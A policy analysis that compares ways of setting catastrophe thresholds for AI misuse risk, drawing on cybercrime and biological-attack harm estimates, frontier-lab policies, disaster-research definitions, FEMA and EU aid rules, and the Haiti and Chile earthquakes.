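The ransomware row for large organisations shows how much this could matter. AI adds 3,000 successful attacks to the existing 25,000, at $4 million each, for $12 billion in added harm. Suppose the extra attacks overstretched the specialists who restore computer systems, and the average cost of all 28,000 attacks rose by 10% (an invented figure). That would add another $11.2 billion, nearly doubling the effect of AI. The general formula could include this increase because it allows harm per success to differ between the two worlds, but someone would first have to estimate how much costs rise when responders are overstretched.

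Scaling by GDP also hides differences in countries' capacity to respond, because it assumes that costs relative to GDP would be the same elsewhere as in Britain, even in countries with few security specialists. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and expect AI-based defences to help large companies and wealthy countries more than small firms, hospitals and poorer countries.

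The baseline also counts some of the response as harm. Defence spending ($100 billion) and firms' spending on investigation and repair (about $125 billion of the business losses) make up 45% of the total. If a government spent an extra $1 billion on protecting its hospitals, measured harm would rise until other losses fell by at least as much. This accounting is reasonable for a company that wants to know what cybercrime costs, but it works badly in a threshold because a society that builds up its capacity to respond would at first appear to suffer more harm.

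Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI brings defenders no benefit, and they test this assumption by reducing the harm from the four cheapest types of attack. Halving that harm lowers the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Removing all of it still leaves $18.25 billion, so their conclusion about public access holds unless AI also helps defenders stop the more skilled attackers.

### Why the method gives no biological threshold

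For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage.

The overall chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage, which limits how much an AI model can raise it by helping with only one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 0.5%, and perfect planning advice can raise it only to 1%. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage. Three independent routes that each work 20% of the time give a 49% chance that at least one works, so a risk estimate that treats the stage as a single obstacle will be too low.

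The structure is clear enough, but there is hardly any data to put into it. Cybercrime analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and records of software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the full sequence succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate all three, but they have no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

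Tests of AI models don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole sequence, that outsiders have validated and that leading models haven't already mastered. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, the best models they list score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts, but that knowledge covers only part of the sequence. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the differences between models may be noise.

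Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a biological threshold would require. Experts would have to estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, because help with planning has already reached its limit. Nobody has yet published such estimates in a form that different companies could share. A capacity-relative rule would need them too, because it depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how many people it would affect.

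### A speed test for AI research

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. A model crosses it if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They don't try to estimate harm because such systems have no historical precedent and could lead to harm in many ways, for example by making weapons easier to build or AI harder to control.

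They derived this from the companies' policies. OpenAI's threshold involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's involves twice the earlier rate for a year. If "several" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress: (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of the company's best model rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4. The speedup is about 2.7 times, which is below the threshold.

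The test can't show that AI caused an acceleration, because a company might simply have bought more computing power. It is also retrospective, because the jump in capability happened before the new model could help with research.

The speed limit also reflects a concern about adaptive capacity, since one reason Anterola and colleagues give for worrying about faster progress is that existing defences may struggle to keep up. But the test measures only the speed of AI progress. Progress at four times the trend might leave slow-moving health services far behind, while software companies that use the new models for defence might cope with six times the trend.

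### The case for a fixed figure

Under a threshold set at a fixed number of deaths, every life counts equally. The 2,000 deaths in Country D were not a catastrophe under the capacity-relative rule, which would be hard to explain to the relatives of the people who died.

Deaths no longer carry equal weight once they are compared with a cut-off. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people and a certain loss of 50 people both mean 50 expected deaths, but a harm threshold of 1,000 deaths covers only the first. A limit on expected harm would treat the two alike. Regulators don't always weigh deaths equally, even when their rules use absolute figures. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite makes the limit on probability a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths is ten times larger. American rules for oil and gas facilities are stricter near schools, hospitals and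 prisons.

Dollar figures weigh harms even less equally, because the same destruction costs more in a rich country. Pairing dollars with deaths also implies a price for a life. With a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, that price is $20 million, which legislators may never have intended.

Fixed figures also make risks comparable. If developers measure cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, they can spend their safety budgets where they prevent the most harm. Murray and colleagues add that the public can compare AI with better-studied dangers such as aviation. Shared thresholds would also make companies easier to compare. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack three times as often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger.

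Two dollar figures are comparable only if they cover the same events and the same period. Anterola and colleagues compare a yearly total of $67.9 billion with California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident, and they acknowledge the mismatch. In their table, only the last two types of attack cost at least $1 billion per success on average, and AI adds about $10 million a year to the expected harm from those two. That is roughly 1/7,000 of the total, although some attacks through software suppliers would also exceed $1 billion.

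Other figures vary just as widely with the choice of unit. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, pointed out that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the survey's $20 billion threshold for catastrophe. By contrast, a report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, found that to be catastrophic, an attack on the American power grid would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

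There is also no obvious cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register sets the cut-off at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in costs, while the US emergency agency FEMA describes "extraordinary levels" of casualties and disruption without giving a number. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

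Outsiders can also check a number more easily than a phrase. If a developer predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and damage barely changes, the developer was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove, as Murray and colleagues point out.

The data on cybercrime are too poor for smaller-scale checks. An extra $1 billion in damage would be only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that even much larger increases would be impossible to detect directly. A model could therefore cross the threshold without anyone being able to show it afterwards. The researchers suggest watching for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and having a panel of experts judge whether damage has risen by, say, 20%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns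 more generally against settling too early on simplified risk scores. For now, auditors can much more reliably check whether a model completes a simulated attack than how many dollars of harm would follow.

Finally, a fixed figure leaves a company less discretion. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable after all. The company also can't raise the limit by claiming that hospitals or security teams would cope.

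It can still lower the estimate. Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors in the cyber calculation without measurements. Those factors put trusted access below the $1 billion line, but factors a little over three times as high would put it above. A company that wanted to release a model would have reason to prefer the lower factors. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that none controls the final result, and having regulators verify the estimates.

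Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice doctored numbers. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to an expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of records. A reviewer of a biological model would have almost no past attacks to compare the numbers with.

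## Catastrophe as harm beyond the capacity to respond

Disaster researchers have usually considered a society's capacity to respond, such as its number of hospital beds, as well as the number of deaths, which can be counted without knowing that capacity. Many of them define a disaster, or the worse kind of event they call a catastrophe, by whether the affected people could still respond and keep their society running. Governments have built versions of this idea into public rules, mostly to decide who gets aid, but most of those rules use something easier to count than capacity, such as population or national income.

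### From disaster to catastrophe

In 1950, the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center assembled the first team of social scientists to study disasters, according to *The Characteristics of Catastrophes and Their Social Evolution* (2008). The team's definition is named after Charles Fritz, who published a version in 1961. Holdeman, in an article for emergency managers, quotes Fritz's definition of a disaster as an event "concentrated in time and space" in which a society, or a fairly self-sufficient part of one, suffers such danger and loss that it can no longer perform some or all of its essential functions.

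This isn't quite a capacity-relative rule. If an earthquake cut off a city's water for a month but tankers supplied everyone, an essential function would have stopped even though responders met the need. Holdeman comes closer in the same article by observing that all the definitions involve a social system that cannot meet its own needs and requires help from elsewhere.

Researchers complained from early on that the word "disaster" covered too much. A tornado that hits one neighbourhood has little in common with the 2004 tsunami in the Indian Ocean, which struck hundreds of communities in at least a dozen countries. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who had worked with Fritz on the original definition, wanted a separate term for the larger events. In *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), he argued that planners should treat the three differently. After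 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, he set out six features of a catastrophe in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC):

- The event damages most or all of a community's buildings, usually including the bases of its emergency services.
- Local officials cannot do their usual jobs, so outsiders have to take over.
- Nearby communities cannot help, because the event has hit them too.
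- Most everyday services, such as schools, water, electricity and phones, stop at the same time.
- National media cover the event for longer and check their stories less, so more rumours spread.
- National politicians become directly involved.

The first four features describe a loss of capacity to respond. The last two are mostly consequences, and they would make poor threshold tests because they depend on journalists and politicians as well as on the damage.

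Quarantelli's list contains no number of deaths, so an event can count as a catastrophe when a deadlier one does not. He treats Hurricane Hugo, which struck St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands in 1989, as a catastrophe and the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 as a major disaster, although the earthquake killed at least 5,000 people and the hurricane killed only a handful on St. Croix. Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on the island, so those who lost their homes could not move in with relatives nearby, as people usually do after a disaster. The earthquake destroyed less than 2% of Mexico City's housing, and those who had to leave their homes stayed with friends and family in the same metropolitan area.

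In Quarantelli's examples, the event also destroys hospital beds or keeps staff away, whereas Country B ran out of beds because too many patients arrived at once. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical personnel in some Indonesian towns. In New Orleans, anecdotal reports suggested that only about two-thirds of police officers showed up for duty and stayed. A count of beds and police officers made the day before would have badly overstated what these places could do. A capacity-relative rule therefore has to use the capacity that remains after the event, especially for cyberattacks, which can shut down a hospital without injuring anyone outside it.

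Quarantelli developed his criteria from hurricanes, earthquakes and accidents. He noted that researchers disagreed about whether terrorist attacks counted as disasters, and he knew of nobody who had worked out whether some attacks might be catastrophes. Applying his criteria to AI misuse therefore extends his work. This seems reasonable, though an attacker, unlike a hurricane, can choose to strike the emergency services first.

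Later definitions also emphasize response. Peek (2021) writes in *Sociology of Disasters* that a catastrophe can affect several communities, states or nations and impairs each community's emergency response system. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, written from the point of view of crisis managers, sets the threshold where the resources and structures meant to respond "become overwhelmed and break down".

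### How the UN changed its definition

The UN's 2009 definition of a disaster required a serious disruption, with widespread losses, that was too great for the people affected to manage without outside help. The current definition, from 2017, no longer includes the need for outside help, and only the note quoted in the first section still mentions the limits of a community's capacity.

The UN's disaster office, UNISDR, moved the condition into a comment early in the drafting, in its *Proposed Updated Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2015), a background paper for the government experts who would settle the text. The drafters had searched about 35,000 documents and 220 glossaries to see how people used the terms, and had consulted specialists. The government experts then dropped the requirement that losses be widespread, added the words "at any scale", and inserted capacity into the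 list of conditions that combine with a hazard to produce a disaster.

The final text also adds capacity to the definition of disaster risk, which the 2015 draft had described as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Under the 2009 definition, an event was a disaster only if it exceeded the affected society's capacity to cope, whereas the 2017 definition treats capacity as one of the conditions that contribute to a disaster. An AI developer adopting a capacity-relative rule could cite the UN's old definition in support, but not its current one.

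A likely reason for the change is that governments had to report their losses under the Sendai Framework, the UN's plan for reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030. The plan covers small and frequent disasters as well as large ones. A statistical office can count the deaths in a flood without deciding whether the town coped. The targets in the report to the UN General Assembly accordingly use deaths per 100,000 people and economic losses relative to global GDP. These figures adjust for the size of the population or economy but don't measure the ability to respond.

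Parts of the older idea remain in the subcategories. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the current online glossary, defines a small-scale disaster as one that affects only local communities that need outside help. A large-scale disaster affects a society that needs national or international help. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a flood a town managed alone could be a disaster "at any scale" but would be neither small-scale nor large-scale.

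### A ladder of crises for AI

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers applied this way of thinking to AI in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They thought people in AI policy used "catastrophic" and "existential" too loosely, and proposed ranking crises by a state's relative ability to respond.

| Level | Response and effects |
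| --- | --- |
| Emergency | Calls for local crisis management |
| Disaster | Calls for regional crisis management |
| Catastrophe | Requires the highest levels of state response; the effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and cause large-scale losses of life or economic vitality |
| Existential event | Threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and leads to the irreversible collapse of civilisation or to human extinction |

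Their examples of possible AI catastrophes include biological weapons developed faster with AI, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons by AI-enabled command systems. They also warn that AI could weaken a state's ability to cope by degrading the information the public relies on, so AI could both help cause a crisis and make the response worse.

Some current definitions fit CNAS's scheme poorly. A fire that kills 51 people would usually need a local or regional response in the United States, so it would rank as an emergency or a disaster, but the same number of deaths is enough for a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the destabilisation of global systems and also for existential threats, which are more severe than a catastrophe by CNAS's standard.

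The definition of a catastrophe is partly absolute, since it requires large-scale losses. Country C, the small island with 200 patients and 20 beds, would need its government's full attention and still could not manage. Whether its 91 deaths are "large-scale" depends on whether one compares them with the island's population or the world's.

The word "mismanaged" matters even more, because it makes the classification depend on how a government behaves. Suppose that two countries have enough vaccine to stop an outbreak, but one government hides the first cases for a month. The outbreak could be a catastrophe in that country and a disaster in the other, even though both had the capacity to stop it. Drexel and Withers consider AI catastrophes especially likely to originate in China, partly because of its government's record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents.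 A developer who used this definition would have to predict how well governments will behave, which is much harder than measuring their resources.

The levels also depend on how a country organises its government. In Germany, a town and then a state might respond to a serious chemical accident before the federal government became involved. In Singapore, a city-state, the national government would be involved almost immediately. If the level of government were the only test, the same accident could count as a catastrophe in Singapore but not in Germany, because Singapore has fewer layers of administration.

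At the highest level of this scheme, harm is measured against the combined capacity of all states. An event that overwhelmed thirty countries but left the rest able to help would still count as a catastrophe. For threats of this size, the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists the potential to "bypass established response and recovery capacity" as one feature among several, alongside others such as global reach and irreversible changes to society.

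CNAS's definition gives no units for a state's ability to respond, so nobody could calculate a capability threshold from it alone. Public officials who hand out disaster aid or dispatch ambulances have had to be more exact.

### Public rules that already use capacity

The table shows five rules in current use. Only the last directly compares the people who need help with the resources available to help them.

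| Rule | What it decides | Test | What represents capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Public Assistance | Whether federal officials recommend aid for public repairs and emergency work | At least $2.01 in costs per resident of the state, and at least $1 million in total | Population |
| US Individual Assistance | Whether they recommend aid for households | Cost of the aid divided by the state's capacity; a higher ratio makes approval more likely | The state's finances |
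| EU Solidarity Fund, major disasters | Whether a country qualifies for aid | Direct damage above €3 billion in 2011 prices, or above 0.6% of national income | National income, for smaller economies |
| EM-DAT | Whether an event enters an international disaster database | At least 10 deaths, at least 100 people affected, a state of emergency, or an appeal for international help | A government's decision to declare an emergency or appeal for help |
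| Mass-casualty incident | Whether medical responders abandon routine procedures | More patients than local resources can manage by routine procedures | Staff, beds and vehicles |

#### The American rule: population

A governor can ask the president to declare a major disaster when an event overwhelms the state's capacity to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters* (2017). To advise the president on aid for public repairs, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares the estimated cost per state resident with a threshold. It set the threshold at $1 in 1986 and left it unchanged until 1999, according to FEMA (2020). Since then, it has raised the threshold with inflation and has also required at least $1 million in damage, an amount it believed even the least populous states could absorb.

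FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* gives the figure for 2004 as $1.11 per person. It has been $2.01 since 1 October 2026, and the equivalent for a county is $5.03, as reported in PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). The line for a whole state is therefore

the larger of $1 million and (population × $2.01)

Maryland shows how low this is. The county populations in the Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025* add up to 6,177,224, which gives

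6,177,224 × $2.01 ≈ $12.4 million

Maryland's economy produces more than $500 billion a year, so the threshold is less than 0.003% of annual output. A state that has just crossed it probably still has money and engineers available.

The Vermont League of Cities and Towns (VLCT) nonetheless tells its members that meeting the thresholds indicates damage beyond the capabilities of the state and county. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2012 that the figure was artificially low and did not accurately reflect a state's ability to respond or recover without federal help.

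GAO criticized FEMA partly for not adjusting the figure for inflation between 1986 and 1999. The figure was $1.35 at the time of the report, but would have been $2.07 with those adjustments. If it had followed personal income instead, it would have reached $3.57 by 2011. GAO found that, of 508 disaster declarations from fiscal years 2004 to 2011, 25% would have fallen short of the inflation-adjusted figure and 44% of the income-adjusted one. Making up for the missed inflation today would raise the figure from $2.01 to about $3.08 and Maryland's threshold to about $19 million.

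Adjusting for prices would still treat rich and poor places alike. Montgomery County, one of the wealthiest counties in the country, has 1,062,061 residents and a threshold of about $5.3 million. Somerset County, one of the poorest in Maryland, has 24,620 residents and a threshold of about $124,000. Both thresholds equal $5.03 per person, although Montgomery could raise the money far more easily. GAO suggested that FEMA consider a measure such as total taxable resources, which estimates how much income a state could tax.

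When FEMA considers aid for households, it divides the estimated cost of the assistance by the state's capacity to respond. The higher the ratio, the more likely FEMA is to approve the request. This test measures harm relative to capacity, at least for money. It has no fixed cut-off, and states judge their chances from a table of past approval rates. In a later review, GAO found that the table used data from 2008 to 2016, and that data from 2020 to 2023 would give higher approval rates for every range of ratios. A state that relied on the old table could underestimate its chances of getting help.

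The American system also has a second, higher threshold. The federal government normally pays 75% of eligible costs, but it may pay up to 90% once federal spending on a disaster reaches $189 per state resident, the 2026 figure in FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026). For Maryland, that is about $1.17 billion, or 94 times the first threshold. The word "disaster" thus covers an enormous range of costs, and officials increase aid in steps to match.

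Meeting the first threshold doesn't guarantee aid. FEMA also weighs insurance, recent disasters, local damage and earlier work to reduce hazards, and the president makes the final decision. This flexibility lets officials help a small, badly hit area even when the statewide figure is low, but it also makes decisions harder to predict than if they depended on a single number.

Some officials think that such a low threshold discourages states from building their own capacity. In April 2025, Cameron Hamilton, then the acting head of FEMA, drafted a memo that proposed raising the state figure by 400%. He later testified that the current figures discourage preparedness and insurance purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?*. Raising today's figure by 400% would put Maryland's threshold at about $62 million.

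The FEMA Review Council also recommended a higher threshold and a minimum amount that a state must spend each year before it can request a declaration. In its *FEMA Review Council Report*, the advocacy group Texas Appleseed accepts that some states may have more capacity than the current figures reflect, but objects that rural and poor areas already struggle to meet the current thresholds and would become less resilient with less help. Both sides could be right, because a higher threshold per person would encourage rich states to prepare but cut off places that have little money to prepare with.

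#### The European rule: a sum or a share of income

The EU created its Solidarity Fund after floods in central Europe in 2002. For a major natural disaster, the line is

the smaller of €3 billion (in 2011 prices) and 0.6% of gross national income

The two figures are equal when a country's income is €500 billion, so the threshold is absolute for larger economies and based on income for smaller ones. Without the fixed sum, Germany could suffer €20 billion in damage and not qualify.

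Croatia is one of the smaller economies. Its national income was about €50 billion when an earthquake struck near Zagreb in March 2020, so its line was about €300 million. The earthquake killed one person and caused about €11.6 billion in direct damage, nearly 40 times the line. The fund normally pays 2.5% of the damage below the line and 6% of the damage above it:

0.025 × €300 million + 0.06 × €11,300 million ≈ €685 million

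Croatia received €684 million, enough to cover about 6% of the damage. The threshold determined only whether Croatia qualified for help, and most of the cost was left to others.

Relative to the size of the economy, Croatia's threshold was more than 200 times as high as Maryland's. Each union could describe its rule as a test of whether a disaster is too much for one state to bear alone. But the gap is so wide that the thresholds must depend largely on how much of the cost each union wants to share.

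The EU Solidarity Fund has a separate threshold for regional disasters, normally direct damage of more than 1.5% of the region's GDP, or 1% in remote territories such as Réunion. A storm can therefore overwhelm a region without counting as a major disaster for the whole country. In 2020 the EU extended the fund to public health emergencies in which the government spends more than €1.5 billion in 2011 prices, or 0.3% of national income, on the emergency response. This comes closer to measuring the strain on responders, but a country that let people die untreated would spend less and might not qualify.

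#### EM-DAT and mass casualties

The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters, at the University of Louvain in Belgium, runs the disaster database EM-DAT. The centre describes a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity and leads to a request for outside help. EM-DAT's entry criteria are broader, because an event needs to meet only one of the four conditions in the table. A bus crash that kills ten people qualifies even if ambulances reach everyone within minutes. Country A from the opening example would also qualify.

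The broad criteria suit a database, since researchers can discard events they don't need but can't study events that nobody recorded. They would work less well as a definition of catastrophe. The two conditions closest to capacity, a state of emergency and an appeal for help, also depend on politics. A poor government may ask for help it could have managed without, and a proud or secretive one may refuse help its people badly need. After Cyclone Nargis killed more than 130,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, its military rulers at first kept out most foreign aid workers.

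Doctors come closest to using a definition based only on the capacity to respond. The World Health Organization describes a mass-casualty incident as one that produces more patients at one time than local resources can manage using routine procedures. Twenty badly injured people might therefore be a mass-casualty incident for a rural hospital with two surgeons but not for a group of city hospitals.

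The label is a signal for responders to call for help, sort patients by urgency and change how they treat them. Quarantelli describes disasters in general in a similar way. Hospitals give each patient less care and put more effort into distributing patients fairly among the available facilities. The medical rule can be relative to capacity because the people who apply it know roughly how many beds and surgeons they have that day.

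Even so, some emergency services set numbers in advance, such as five or more patients for the lowest level of alert. The first ambulance crew at a crash can count patients much faster than it can find out how many operating theatres are free. An AI developer is even less able to judge hospital capacity, because it has to make its decision months or years before an attack.

### Hard cases

#### Many deaths, well handled

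One defence of a rule that excludes Country D's 2,000 deaths is that the label "catastrophe" should identify events that call for a different kind of response, and D's hospitals could carry on as usual. That is a good reason for an ambulance service to use the rule, but a weaker one for a company that wants to prevent the deaths.

The rule is harder to apply to deaths that occur too quickly for anyone to respond. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, but New York's hospitals received far fewer injured patients than they had prepared for. If the test compares patients with hospital capacity, the attacks were not a catastrophe. Quarantelli asked how to classify the attacks but left the question open.

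A capacity-relative rule needs a separate limit for losses that no response could have reduced, such as immediate deaths. Without one, the rule either overlooks those deaths or, if it counts them as needs that nobody could meet, treats every fatal car crash as exceeding the capacity to respond. The limit would have to be an absolute number, or at least a share of the population.

#### A small event on an island

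Hurricane Maria struck Dominica, a Caribbean state of about 70,000 people, in September 2017 and left about 65 people dead or missing. The official assessment put physical damage at about $930 million and the total, including lost income, at 226% of the country's yearly GDP. Dominica could not recover from losses this large without outside help.

Suppose a cyberattack or a weapon had done the same harm with an AI model's help. Whether the harm met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, might depend on how officials counted the missing and the injured. It would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An absolute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary accidents in a large country can therefore also exclude harm that nearly ruins a small one.

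A fixed minimum can have the same effect within a relative rule. The US Virgin Islands had 87,146 residents at the 2020 census, so $2.01 per person would set the threshold at about $175,000. FEMA's $1 million minimum applies instead, which is about $11.50 per person, nearly six times the ordinary figure. FEMA chose the minimum with the least populous states in mind, and it affects small island territories most.

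The capacity-relative rule works well for Dominica only if it measures Dominica's own capacity, because the world as a whole could easily have paid for the damage. A single family is too small a unit, since most families can't deal with a house fire alone. Quarantelli's third criterion suggests a sensible middle course, which is to include the neighbours who could actually come and help. In September 2017, several of Dominica's neighbours were repairing damage from Hurricane Irma, which had struck two weeks earlier.

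#### Slow harm without an emergency

Fritz limited disasters to events concentrated in time and space, which would exclude harm that builds up over years. Later definitions are broader. Peek writes that a disaster need not be concentrated in time or space, and the UN's category of slow-onset disasters includes drought, rising seas and epidemics. The UN also recognises that the effects of frequent disasters can accumulate or become chronic.

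A wider definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because response capacity has a period attached to it. Suppose that hospitals can treat 1,000 poisoning victims a day, and that criminals with AI help cause 100 cases a day for ten years. If 5% of treated patients die, as in the opening example, then

100 × 3,650 × 0.05 = 18,250 deaths

The hospitals never fill more than a tenth of their beds, so demand never exceeds their capacity. Yet the total number of deaths is nine times that in Country D.

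One remedy is to measure a resource that runs down over time, such as a government's reserves or a stock of antidote. If the country had 200,000 doses and could not make more, it would run out after 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Another is to consider adaptive capacity, such as whether the authorities could have stopped the poisonings within, say, a year. That would include the case, but someone would have to decide how long a society may reasonably take to adapt.

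Absolute rules can miss slow harm too if they apply to each incident separately, as the FRONTIER Act does. An absolute limit on yearly deaths would catch the harm in the first year, when 1,825 people died, if the limit was no higher than that.

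## Vulnerability: why equal hazards do unequal damage

In the opening example, the same chemical attack killed nine times as many people in Country B as in Country A. Since the 1970s, many disaster researchers have argued that real disasters follow this pattern. In their view, the damage depends not only on the earthquake or storm but also on where people live, what they can afford and what their governments do for them. Death records mostly support this view, but almost all of them concern natural hazards.

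### Taking nature out of natural disasters

The idea that a disaster's damage depends on people's vulnerability as well as the hazard is older than disaster research. After an earthquake destroyed Lisbon in 1755, Rousseau pointed out to Voltaire that people, not nature, had packed so many tall houses together there. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner revived the argument in a 1976 *Nature* article, "Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters". Records showed that disasters and deaths had increased over the preceding decades, above all in poor countries, but showed no change in geology or climate large enough to explain the increase, so the three concluded that people had become more vulnerable.

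Rising disaster counts were weak evidence for this, since better reporting and population growth also raise them. But the main idea, that an extreme event becomes a disaster only when it hits vulnerable people, didn't depend on the counts.

Some later writers went further. *Unnatural hazards*, an essay on the disaster research site RADIX, argues that vulnerability must explain why a hazard sometimes leads to disaster and sometimes doesn't. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* calls vulnerabilities "the fundamental cause of disasters". The essay's argument shows that a hazard isn't enough to cause a disaster, but it doesn't show that vulnerability matters more, because even a badly built town can't have an earthquake disaster without an earthquake.

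### The Pressure and Release model

The best-known account of where vulnerability comes from is the Pressure and Release model, which Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Wisner set out in *At Risk* (1994, revised in 2004). They pictured people caught between two pressures, a hazard on one side and a chain of social causes on the other. "Release" means easing the social pressure. Their shorthand is

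risk = hazard × vulnerability

The social chain has three stages, and Haiti before its 2010 earthquake can illustrate each of them.

Vulnerability starts with root causes, which are the distribution of power and resources in a society and the beliefs that justify it. These causes may be centuries old and far from where the disaster happens. In 1825 France made Haiti pay compensation to its former slaveholders, and Haiti was still repaying the resulting debts in the 1940s. That left less money for roads, schools and public officials.

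Dynamic pressures turn root causes into danger in a particular place. They include rapid urban growth, debt, deforestation and a lack of trained people. Port-au-Prince had fewer than 200,000 residents in 1950 and about 3 million by 2010, and the authorities could not plan or inspect construction on that scale.

The result is unsafe conditions, such as dangerous sites, weak buildings, families without savings and towns without emergency plans. In Port-au-Prince, many people lived in heavy concrete-block houses with little steel reinforcement, often on steep slopes, and nobody enforced a building code.

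The hazard then arrives from the other side. For Haiti it was an earthquake, at 4:53 on a Tuesday afternoon.

The order of the stages matters for policy. Engineers can strengthen existing houses, but if the city keeps growing without inspectors, builders will soon put up more unsafe ones. The model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how many of the deaths in 2010 resulted from the debt of 1825. People can also make a chain this long fit almost any outcome. Because the model is static, Blaikie and his co-authors added a second one that follows what households own and earn before and after a disaster. Unsafe conditions are the most useful stage for estimating the harm from a future attack, because surveyors can record them in advance.

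### Haiti and Chile

The early 2010 earthquakes in Haiti and Chile are the usual example of unequal damage. The physical data in the table come mainly from Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* and its companion page on Chile. Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source, while the Mercalli scale rates the shaking at a particular place from I to XII.

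| | Haiti, 12 January | Chile, 27 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 35 km |
| Epicentre | 25 km from Port-au-Prince | 105 km from Concepción, offshore |
| Shaking | VIII in Port-au-Prince, X in three towns | VIII in Concepción |
| Deaths | 46,000 to 316,000 (disputed) | About 525 |

The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, yet at least 88 times as many people died in Haiti. Earthquake Tracker's *2010 Haiti Earthquake*, the source for the Chilean death toll, attributes the difference to building codes and infrastructure.

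But the hazards were not equal, and magnitude is a poor way to compare them. Shaking weakens with distance and depth, and giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations that are less likely to knock down walls, according to scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. The table suggests that Port-au-Prince and Concepción shook about equally hard, but the NZ Herald reported that the US Geological Survey placed Port-au-Prince among eight Haitian cities and towns with "violent" to "extreme" shaking, which would be intensity IX or X.

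Exposure also differed, but not by enough to explain the whole gap in deaths. Florida International University estimates that 4.46 million people lived in Haiti's main area of impact, whereas the area nearest Chile's epicentre was thinly populated. By even the lowest estimate of Haiti's death toll, about 1% of those people died. At that rate, Chile's 525 deaths would mean that only about 51,000 people were exposed, but Concepción alone has more than 200,000 residents. Some of the Chilean victims also drowned in a tsunami, so collapsing buildings killed fewer than 525 people.

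Stronger shaking in some Haitian towns probably explains part of the remaining difference, and weaker buildings probably explain much of the rest. Chile had enforced earthquake codes for decades and had frequent earthquakes to learn from, while no living Haitian had experienced one in Haiti. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

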